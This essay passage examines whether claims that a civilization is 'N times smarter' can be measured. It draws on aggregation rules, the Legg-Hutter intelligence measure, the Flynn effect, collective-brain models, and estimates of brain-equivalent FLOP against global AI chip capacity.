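Suppose separability holds and the two medical skills count equally at the start. There is still a choice of averages, and it matters enormously. The formula that economists use most often, which Baqaee and Farhi give in a footnote, covers all the usual ones. For a gain of a in one skill and b in the other, the combined gain is

N = (½ a^r + ½ b^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

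Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which expresses how easily one skill can replace the other. For two inputs that a firm buys, it is the percentage by which the firm shifts its mix when their relative price changes by 1 percent. With a = 100 and b = 2:

| Rule | σ | Combined gain | If A grew without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | infinite | 51 | no ceiling |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 14 | no ceiling |
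| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The arithmetic mean fits two skills that work independently. Suppose half of all cures used to come from data and half from the bedside, and the data side now cures 100 times as many patients. Cures from both sides count equally. This assumes that enough patients have diseases that the data side can cure.

The harmonic mean fits a job done in steps. A doctor used to spend an hour analyzing each patient's data and an hour on the examination. The analysis now takes 36 seconds and the examination 30 minutes, so the doctor finishes in 30.6 minutes instead of 120, which is 3.9 times as fast. Even if the analysis were instantaneous, the examination would still take half an hour, so the doctor would be only 4 times as fast.

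The minimum fits a clinic where separate staff do the two steps and cannot swap jobs. The examiners see twice as many patients as before, and the analysts spend most of the day waiting. If the clinic retrained most of its analysts as examiners, its gain would rise from 2 to 3.9. So the right average depends partly on how people organize the work, and it can change while everybody's skill stays the same.

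Under the geometric mean, doubling either skill multiplies the total by about 1.4, no matter how far ahead the other skill is. Strength in one skill partly makes up for weakness in the other, with diminishing returns but no upper limit.

The geometric mean also has the technical advantage of giving the same result whichever year's skills are set to 1. Setting both skills to 1 at the beginning makes the arithmetic mean grow 51-fold. Setting them to 1 at the end is just as reasonable, but then A began at 0.01 and B at 0.5, so the arithmetic mean rose from 0.255 to 1, a gain of only 3.9-fold. The geometric mean grows 14-fold in either case. That is a good reason to prefer it when nobody knows which year's values to use, but it is not evidence that skills substitute for one another at the rate it implies.

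For small changes, the choice among most of these rules hardly matters. If A had risen by 2 percent and B by 1 percent, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means would all give 1.5 percent, and only the minimum would differ, at 1 percent. This is why an economist can use a rough aggregate to track growth of a few percent a year without large errors. Forecasts of a civilization many times smarter involve large and uneven changes, for which the rules produce widely different results.

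Equal weights were also an assumption. If data work had originally taken 90 percent of the doctor's time, the harmonic mean would be 17 instead of 3.9, and the arithmetic mean would be 90.

### Weighting every possible task

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to settle the weights by a formal rule that covers every task at once. They describe an agent by its policy π, which is the rule by which it chooses its actions. They place the agent in an environment μ, which could be a game, a maze or a stock market, and which gives it rewards that total at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

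Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment on some reference computer. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate.

The weights favour simple environments. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. The weights have to shrink somehow, or the sum over infinitely many environments would not be finite. Legg and Hutter also had a philosophical reason for favouring simplicity. Occam's razor holds that a reasoner should give simpler explanations more credit, and the measure rewards agents that do.

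The formula is attractive because it does not mention humans or human tests and applies to any agent, possibly even to a whole civilization if one treats its combined actions as those of a single agent with a single reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. But no program can calculate K for every environment, so one can only approximate the score. The measure is also a weighted sum, so, as with the arithmetic mean, enough success at one thing makes up for failure at another.

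The choice of reference computer is the biggest problem. Suppose there are only two environments, one for each medical skill. The agent's reward rises from 0.005 to 0.5 for data work and from 0.25 to 0.5 for bedside work, so the gains are again 100-fold and twofold. On one reference computer, the data environment takes 10 bits to describe and the bedside environment takes 20, so the data environment has 1,024 times the weight and the agent's score rises 95-fold. On another computer the lengths are reversed, and the score only doubles.

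Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the full measure depends just as heavily on the choice of reference computer. For any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, one can choose a reference computer that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes, even if the agent does nothing. On that computer, a very short program describes an environment that withholds all future rewards as soon as an agent departs from the chosen agent's behaviour. That environment then outweighs nearly all the others in the score. The same method can lower scores, so an agent that is optimal according to one reference computer can score close to the minimum according to another.

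These reference computers are contrived, and one could reasonably reply that nobody would choose them, but we lack a principle for identifying the natural ones. As with the bits in Hernández-Orallo's exam, changing the reference computer can shift each program's length by up to a fixed amount, and here a shift of only 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect every such scheme to have an alternative that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. They expect this even if someone lists all types of task, weights them, scores a system on each, adds a penalty for incompetence at the important ones, and arrives at a score of 3.56.

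### A loose label and a real gap

If every total is somewhat arbitrary, perhaps intelligence isn't a single thing. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in "The Betterness Explosion", a June 2011 essay that Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists among Hanson's main writings on AI risk. Hanson imagined people looking for a grand theory of betterness that would let them improve everything from cars to marriages. He saw little reason to expect such a theory, because "better" mostly reflects what people want. He took a similar view of intelligence. In his account, it is an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks, and it comes from many separate mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it.

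Some of Hanson's readers replied that the comparison is unfair because learning from evidence helps with nearly every mental task, while nothing comparable helps with both cars and marriages. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the difference between minds such a general skill explains. Hanson defines intelligence as an average over tasks, so he does not rule out an index of it. He does reject the idea that the index measures a single cause. Similarly, a country's price level is an average over many goods rather than the price of any one of them.

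Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, where he called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, zoologists could rank an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from dimmest to brightest, but they have no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Kelly adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no single mind will beat specialists at everything.

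The argument about trade-offs is much weaker for a civilization than for a mind. Kelly himself observes that machines as a class outdo any individual human's physical achievements, although no single machine outdoes an average person at everything. A civilization is also a class, and it can have a different specialist for every task, so no one mind needs every skill.

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No." They grant that more computing hardware may not always produce smarter AI, and that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. But they point out that humans are far beyond chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either. A similar gap could open between AI and humans, they argue, even if no one could put a number on it.

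Kelly's squirrel illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's point better than his own. The squirrel is better with acorns than people are, but people still decide whether the forest stays. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that some combinations of abilities win almost every contest that matters to both sides, and the history of humans and other animals supports that much. That history does not support "ten times", and they do not claim that it does.

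*Davis on AI capability and motivation* takes the same position at greater length. It is a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Davis had accused Bostrom of assuming that intelligence has a well-defined, one-dimensional value. MIRI answers that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, doesn't need that assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers had restated the argument in terms of programming ability and the reasoning abilities that accompany it. If better programmers build still better programmers, and the other abilities improve too, then all these abilities increase rapidly together. The restatement makes it easier to see that whether they improve together is an empirical question.

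MIRI also defends the loose use of such words with a story about a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago. The merchant notices that writing preserves good ideas and that good ideas lead to others, and concludes that society's "knowledge level" will grow ever faster if writing spreads. Nobody could measure a knowledge level then or now, and there turned out to be several different explosions of knowledge. The merchant would still have been more right than contemporaries who expected no change. But the merchant predicted only that knowledge would grow at an increasing pace, and would have had no basis for predicting a thousandfold increase.

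### The general factor in people and in societies

Psychologists have one number that summarizes many mental abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at mental rotation. A statistical method called factor analysis extracts a general factor, g, from these correlations. This factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people across a varied set of tests. That is a lot for a single number, and it might seem to refute the view that intelligence is only a label.

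The general factor of intelligence, g, describes how people differ from one another, and several mechanisms could produce it. Hanson points out that a common factor would appear even if the brain's modules varied independently, as long as most tasks use many of them. If two tests each draw equally on ten independent modules and share five of them, their scores will correlate at 0.5, even though no general ability exists.

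A correlation between skills among individuals also does not imply that those skills rise together in a whole population. James Flynn estimated that between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 IQ points on a test of finding similarities between concepts but only about 2 on arithmetic, even though children who were good at one of these tests in any one year tended to be good at the other. To say that a civilization has become smarter, somebody needs to measure the change over time.

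A civilization also depends on things that no individual has, such as courts, libraries and supply chains, and individual test scores don't measure these. One could look for a general factor among groups, as researchers on collective intelligence have done with small teams, but factor analysis needs many cases and there is only one worldwide civilization.

A similar doubt applies to AI systems, for which MIRI sees no obvious reason to expect a number as informative as g. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that the link between IQ tests and broader capacities holds, at best, in one species. Bostrom, whom MIRI quotes, asks what we would learn if told that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. The AI might be a bundle of special-purpose methods for solving IQ puzzles, with less general ability than an ordinary adult.

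### Better at everything

Dominance compares civilizations without weights or averages. A civilization dominates an earlier one if it is at least as good at every skill and better at one or more. In the medical case, A rose 100-fold and B twofold, so medicine improved under any sensible rule for weighing A against B. Dominance requires only a ranking on each skill, not a ratio scale.

It also gives limits on "N times", but only with further assumptions. If each skill has a true zero and the combined gain is an average of the two gains, the combined gain is between 2 and 100. But if the number of cures is proportional to the product A × B, it rises 200-fold, which still counts as "smarter" but exceeds the limit of 100.

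Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ..." (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel), which comes close to dominance. The word "virtually" means that the domains still have to be weighted, because someone has to decide which exceptions are too minor to count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities for a long time, in patterns unlike any human's, and they call this strange intelligence. If they are right, neither AI nor humanity will dominate the other, and whether AI is smarter overall will depend on which skills are on the list.

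A single declining skill can revive the dispute, because the rules may then disagree even on whether there was a gain or a loss. Suppose that in medicine, skill A rises 100-fold while skill B falls by half, perhaps because young doctors stop practising at the bedside. The arithmetic mean rises 50-fold and the geometric mean 7-fold, but the harmonic mean falls slightly and the minimum falls by half.

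A civilization that adds AI and keeps all its old skills should dominate its former self, since it could always leave the AI switched off. But civilizations sometimes lose skills. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons programme had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material for warheads, because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. On a list of skills detailed enough to include making Fogbank, the America of 2005 did not dominate the America of 1985.

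## Separating smarter people from larger populations and better tools

The staff who relearned how to make Fogbank were probably as intelligent as the staff who first made it. A civilization can lose or gain a skill without its people's brains getting better or worse. Whether a gain counts as a gain in intelligence therefore depends on what is included in the thinker, which could be the brain alone, a person with schooling, a person with schooling and a computer, or everybody together. The twentieth century is a useful test because intelligence test scores, populations and tools all grew during it.

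### A century of rising scores

The Flynn effect came to nearly 3 IQ points per decade. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 219 studies of almost 4 million people in 31 countries, covering the years 1909 to 2013. The size of the gain depended on the type of test:

| Type of test | Typical question | Gain per decade, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4.1 |
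| Spatial | decide whether two drawings show the same cube, rotated | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | a mixture of several types | 2.8 |
| Crystallized | name the capital of a country | 2.1 |

Scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars but by only 0.21 during World War II. After 1987, crystallized scores almost stopped rising, while fluid scores rose at about half their previous pace.

Full-scale IQ scores rose by 2.8 points per decade from 1909 to 2013, or 29 points in total. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would score about 71, close to the score of 70 that psychologists often use as a threshold for intellectual disability. Yet the people of 1909 ran railways, banks and universities. James Flynn concluded in 1987 that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence.

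Flynn later gave an example of what may have changed. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, many people in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The test gives full marks for saying that both are mammals. Someone who gives the second answer has learned to sort things into abstract classes, which is a useful skill, especially in science. But it is a narrower improvement than a 29-point gain in general intelligence would be.

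### Why scores can rise more than ability

Psychologists have a formal test for whether a rise in scores reflects a rise in ability. In the usual model, a person's expected score X on one part of a test is

X = τ + λη

Here η is the person's underlying ability, λ is how strongly this part depends on that ability, and τ is the score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. The test has measurement invariance if τ and λ are the same for every generation. Two people of equal ability can then expect equal scores, whenever they were born. If τ has gone up, perhaps because children now practise similar puzzles at school, scores rise even if ability stays the same.

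Suppose λ is 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.6 for puzzles. If ability rises by 10 points, vocabulary scores should rise by 8 and puzzle scores by 6. If vocabulary scores instead rise by 2 and puzzle scores by 12, no single rise in ability fits both, because the vocabulary scores imply a gain of 2.5 points and the puzzle scores a gain of 20.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, tested five sets of results for measurement invariance between generations. Three were Dutch: an adult intelligence test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995 and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from other researchers' published studies. Wicherts and colleagues called the assumption of invariance "untenable", although only some parts of the tests showed a uniform bias. People may still have become more able, but nobody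 can read the size of any improvement directly from the scores.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *To g or Not to g?* followed 1,187 children through three versions of a widely used test between 1957 and 1999, and found that gains on the test's parts were not proportional to how closely each part was tied to general ability. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a conference abstract on a new meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025, reports annual changes from −0.11 to +0.30 points, depending on the ability. It also cautions that failures of invariance limit what can be concluded from these trends.

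### Norwegian brothers

Norway's armed forces have given young men the same test, with the same questions, every year since 1954. According to the magazine Reason, the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Gray (2018), in *IQs are falling*, claimed that "we are getting dumber", based on results from more than 730,000 men.

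Some researchers feared that less able parents were having more children, causing a genetic decline in intelligence that better schooling and nutrition had hidden until about 1975. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) by comparing brothers. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and the younger one does not get systematically worse genes. Such a decline should therefore appear between families but not within them.

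Both the rise and the fall in Norwegian IQ scores appeared within families. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains that a simple comparison, allowing only for birth order, gave a smaller decline among brothers than between families. The two matched fully only after further corrections. One allowed for the tendency of a top scorer's brother to score closer to the average. Another dealt with missing scores, which had become more common and tended to belong to men with low-scoring brothers. Even the simple comparison, however, showed scores rising and then falling. Bratsberg concludes that the causes are environmental, though he cannot identify them from his data.

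It is also unclear whether general ability fell. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) examined the three parts of the Norwegian test separately. Higher scores on figure puzzles accounted for most of the rise until 1993, while lower scores on the word and number parts accounted for most of the decline. Neither trend fitted a change in a general factor. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of army tests, notes that such findings do not rule out a real decline in some abilities. It also mentions two suggested causes of the lower scores. Some of the test's vocabulary has become outdated, and people now rely on digital tools for calculation.

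If the second cause is right, whether Norwegians got worse at arithmetic depends on whether we count their tools as part of the thinker. A conscript may do worse than his father did on the army's test, which he takes without a calculator, but he does far better with a phone, which he can use at work.

Other countries don't follow one pattern either. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found that German students' reasoning with figures, which had improved in Norway, fell by about 5 points per decade between 2012 and 2022. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations among different abilities weakened. If people are specializing more, a single score describes each of them less well than it used to.

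### Averages across nations

Someone might try to build a world total from national average IQs. The psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen started the best-known collection, which they published in 2002 and 2006, and some of their samples were very bad. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reports that their scores for Equatorial Guinea came from a school in Spain for children with disabilities and brain damage. Later compilers removed some of the worst samples, but Wicherts told Retraction Watch, in *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, that the newer version had inherited many of the basic flaws and a bias towards Lynn's expectations. In 2023 the journal Heliyon published *Editorial note to*, which withdrew support from the one analysis in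 an article by Gaygısız and Lajunen (2023) that had relied on Lynn and Vanhanen's figures.

Even with better samples, if a test can change its meaning between a Dutch father and his daughter, it can do so between Dutch and Kenyan pupils, who may differ far more in schooling and familiarity with multiple-choice puzzles. A 15-point gap between two countries is also no larger than the average country's gain over about 54 years in Pietschnig and Voracek's data. Any average of individual scores also leaves out how people work together.

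### Societies as collective brains

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna describe a society as a collective brain. They argue that what it can do depends much more on how many people learn from one another, and how well, than on the talent of its cleverest members. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* makes the strong claim that innovation needs a particular innovator "no more than our thoughts require a specific neuron". It attributes innovation to how connected people are, how accurately they copy one another, and how much their ideas and habits differ.

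Henrich modeled the idea mathematically in 2004, using Tasmania as his example. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people used about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than mainlanders used. Archaeologists have also dug up bone tools that earlier Tasmanians made but later ones did not.

In Henrich's model, everybody in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short of that person, typically by an amount α. Their results vary, with a spread of β, so a few do better than the person they copied. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

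Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A larger population is more likely to produce a lucky improvement, which the next generation can then copy. Skill holds steady when the population N equals e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines below that number. The break-even population is about 1,670 if α is 8 times β, and about 4,550 for a harder skill with α at 9 times β. An island of 4,000 people would keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one, even if its people were born no less intelligent than their ancestors.

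The formula uses the logarithm of population, so growing from 1,000 people to 2,000 adds as much to each generation's progress as growing from 4 billion to 8 billion. Skill z is not measured on a ratio scale by Stevens's test, because adding a constant to everyone's z changes nothing in the model.

In a 2010 study, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested whether larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complex ones, by comparing the tools that ten island societies in Oceania used for fishing and gathering seafood. The islands have similar marine life, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a desert and a forest. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Population size predicted both the number of tools and their complexity, but only loosely. Yap had 43 kinds of tool with about 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19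 with 8,000. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool.

With ten societies, a third factor could easily produce the pattern, a problem that an experiment avoids. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 people into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a fishing net, which took more steps and brought a larger reward. Over repeated rounds, players chose what to make and could look at what others in their group had done. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often, and were more likely to retain both skills. Players could see clearly who had done well and copy the steps, so the game tested the theory under favourable conditions.

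*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with the opposite result. People made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Those with more predecessors had better planes to copy, but flight distances increased over the generations only in the chains with a single predecessor. Even those chains did no better than people who practised alone. The people who saw more planes may have had too much to remember.

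### How far population size explains what societies can do

Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed the theory in 2016. Models like Henrich's assume that people can learn from the most skilled person in the whole population, but in many small societies children learn mainly from parents and close relatives. Vaesen and colleagues also argued that studies of hunter-gatherers had mostly failed to find a link between population size and tools, and that the archaeological record did not support the claimed cases, one of which is Tasmania. According to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools while making more complex things, including canoes and clothes.

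Mark Collard, who joined Vaesen in the critique, had found the predicted link among farmers and herders. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 such groups and found that those with more people had more tools and more complex ones. Among hunter-gatherers in North America, however, he and his colleagues found that the risk of food running out predicted tools better than population size did, according to *Tool use as adaptation*. People in risky places may need more specialized equipment, whatever the size of their population.

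Henrich, Boyd and several colleagues replied that the models do not depend on everyone copying the single best person, and that the right number to count is everyone who shares knowledge. A band of hunter-gatherers that trades and marries with its neighbours belongs to a much larger collective brain than its headcount suggests. This is a fair objection to the negative findings, but it also applies to the positive ones. It makes the theory harder to test, because no census records who learned from whom. The calculations in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* show that when many people learn from one teacher, a population behaves like a much smaller one.

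The result also depends on the model. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less under Herbert Simon's definition of complexity, in which a complex thing consists of parts that people can largely improve separately. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models societies that combine existing inventions into new ones, and there a small increase in population has a disproportionately large effect. Under Henrich's logarithm, each additional person adds less than the one before. So even if larger groups of connected people can do more, there is no agreed formula for how many times more able a group becomes with ten times the people.

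### Chollet's argument about civilization

In 2017 François Chollet used a similar picture of human intelligence to argue against an intelligence explosion. His essay, which Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes and answers at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), describes human brains as "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". Chollet argues that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago, without writing or mathematics, had few chances to use the gift. People with exceptionally high IQs today, he adds, do not gain exceptional power or solve most of the great open problems. No single human could build an AI, because that takes billions of brains accumulating knowledge over thousands of years, and he infers that no single AI will design one greater than itself either. He expects AI to join civilization and advance it at the roughly linear pace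 he sees in past science, with bottlenecks cancelling any sudden improvement.

The first half of this argument fits the evidence from Oceania fairly well, but the inference to AI is weaker. Yudkowsky answers that human brains differ very little from one another. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from the careers of gifted people about what a brain like that could do. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played the board game Go against itself for three days and surpassed what people had learned about the game over many centuries. A single system can therefore overtake a civilization's stored knowledge, at least in one field.

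Go is an unusually favourable field because a computer can simulate all of it and play millions of games. Designing better AI also takes chips, electricity and large experiments. But Chollet would need to show that these bottlenecks slow progress a great deal, not just that they exist. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments, progress might be 50 times faster. If the work is done in steps, so that the harmonic mean applies, this would mean that researchers now spend only about 2 percent of their time on things that faster thinking can't shorten, such as waiting for a computer. If they spend 20 percent, progress would be only about 5 times faster. Neither man measured this share, though the disagreement over speed depends heavily on it.

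Chollet and Yudkowsky also differ on what to count as part of the thinker. Chollet's isolated brain has no library, whereas Yudkowsky's imagined AI can read the whole internet from the start. That AI would already have much of civilization's stored knowledge, so it would not face the poor prospects of a gifted child in the Stone Age.

The collective-brain theory itself gives a reason to expect that AI could speed up progress. An AI model's copies are exact, so α, the loss in copying, would be close to zero in Henrich's formula, and even a small population would keep its skills. A new generation could also arrive in weeks instead of decades. But identical copies tend to have similar ideas. If β, the variation among them, is small, each generation makes little progress, and that progress grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. Henrich wrote the formula for people learning crafts,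 so it can't predict the pace of AI progress. Still, someone can accept Chollet's view of human achievement and expect rapid gains from many AI systems that vary and learn from one another.

Chollet later argued that intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit, so improving it is like making a ball rounder (quoted in Towell, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*). If he means learning efficiency, as in his definition of intelligence, a limit is plausible. It would restrict how much better each thinker could become at learning, but not the number of thinkers, their speed or the knowledge they start with. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence on history. He still worries about technology whose behaviour people cannot fully predict, a worry that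 does not depend on any measure of intelligence.

### Stating what stays fixed

Suppose that in 1960 a country had 100 clerks, each doing 20 long divisions an hour on paper. Today it has 200 clerks, each doing 20 million an hour with a laptop but only 10 on paper. Their total output is 2 million times what it was in 1960. If we hold the number of clerks fixed, the increase is a millionfold. If we also hold their tools fixed, output falls by half. All three figures are correct, so a report could accurately describe either a huge rise or a decline in the country's arithmetic, depending on which figure it used.

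Stored knowledge needs to be counted separately from people and tools. The clerks of 1960 would at first have gained nothing from a crate of laptops, because nobody could have told them how to use one. The effect of a new tool depends on the knowledge already in place, just as the value of skill with patient data depended on hospital records. A comparison that holds knowledge fixed therefore needs to state which knowledge it assumes, since the answer may differ between the knowledge of 1960 and that of today.

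Anyone who says that a civilization has become N times smarter should therefore state whether population, tools and stored knowledge are held fixed, and at what level. They should also state whether AI systems count as tools or as members of the population. If the country adds 1,800 AI clerks, each as productive as a human clerk with a laptop, its total output and its output per human both rise tenfold, but its output per clerk, counting both humans and AIs, stays the same.

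## Counting computation

Whether AI clerks are tools or members of the population stops mattering if one counts only the arithmetic that everybody and everything performs. Operations per second have a true zero, and the operations of brains, laptops and data centres add up without any choice of weights. The count takes four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what one human brain does.
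2. Multiply by the number of people.
3. Estimate how many FLOP per second the world's AI chips can perform.
4. Correct for how much of that capacity is in use, and for how efficient the software is.

Only the second step is easy.

### The brain in FLOP per second

The most thorough attempt at the first step is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher at the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

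The mechanistic method adds up the work of the brain's parts. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal, and an average neuron fires perhaps once every one to ten seconds. So between 10^13 and 10^15 signals reach synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the whole brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds this range plausible and thinks the arguments for a lower figure are stronger than those for a higher one.

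The functional method takes the computation used by a program that already does the job of some part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. For instance, image-recognition networks do part of what the visual cortex does. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina, the other candidate, may be unlike the rest of the brain.

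The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most about that many FLOP per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more computation than such a limit allows.

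The communication method, which he discusses only briefly, is based on how fast information moves around the brain. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), roughly the number of messages a system can pass between its parts each second. It puts the brain at between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Sequoia, the best supercomputer on that test at the time, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, equivalent to somewhere between a thirtieth of a brain and roughly one brain. But Sequoia also performed about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which would make it equivalent to 17 brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each.

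Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match a brain's performance, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is required. These are estimates of how much computation is enough. The minimum is harder to establish and could be far below 10^15. The estimates also assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

### The world's stock of machines

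Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made the best-known count of the world's computers in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007. In 1986, pocket calculators still had the largest share of general-purpose computing. By 2007, the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, and this capacity had grown by 58 percent a year. Hilbert and López compared the total with the nerve impulses in a single brain, at most about 10^17 per second, and considered the two roughly comparable. If we treat an instruction as a FLOP and use Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for a brain, the same computers were equivalent to 6,400 brains.

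AI now runs mainly on specialized chips. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts them in units of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The count covers chips from the five largest designers, including chips waiting to be installed, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

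The latest total, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. To convert this into operations one needs the speed of an H100. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the future of AI, gives its rating as about 15,800, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. Dividing by 8 gives about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so the stock at the end of 2025 came to

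20 million × 2 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^22 operations per second

Lisa Su, the head of the chip maker AMD, gave a higher figure, saying that AI is using 100 zettaflops, or 10^23 FLOP per second, up from one zettaflop in 2022, according to an updated World Economic Forum article (2023). Chip makers often quote speeds for 4-bit numbers, which are about twice the 8-bit speeds, so some of the gap may come from the number format, and Su also has a commercial interest because AMD sells the chips.

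### Musk's forecast as a claim about chips

In 2024 Musk predicted that the "total amount of sentient compute" would exceed that of all humans within five years. PYMNTS suggested that "sentient" might refer to AI that thinks and acts independently. Nobody can tell which chips run such AI, but one can date when all AI chips together outpace all human brains.

At 10^15 FLOP per second a head, 8 billion people come to 8 × 10^24, or 200 times the chips of 2025. If the stock grows by a constant factor each year, then

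years until crossing = ln(ratio) / ln(annual growth)

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the crossing would come 4.4 years after the end of 2025. More recent growth is slower. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares this with a roughly sixfold surge in 2023. Most of the stock is always recent, so its growth rate moves towards that of new sales. At 2.5-fold a year, the crossing would take 5.8 years.

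| FLOP per second per brain | All 8 billion people | Crossing at 3.3-fold growth | Crossing at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | summer 2026 | autumn 2026 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | mid-2030 | late 2031 |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | spring 2034 | late 2036 |
| 10^21 | 8 × 10^30 | start of 2042 | late 2046 |

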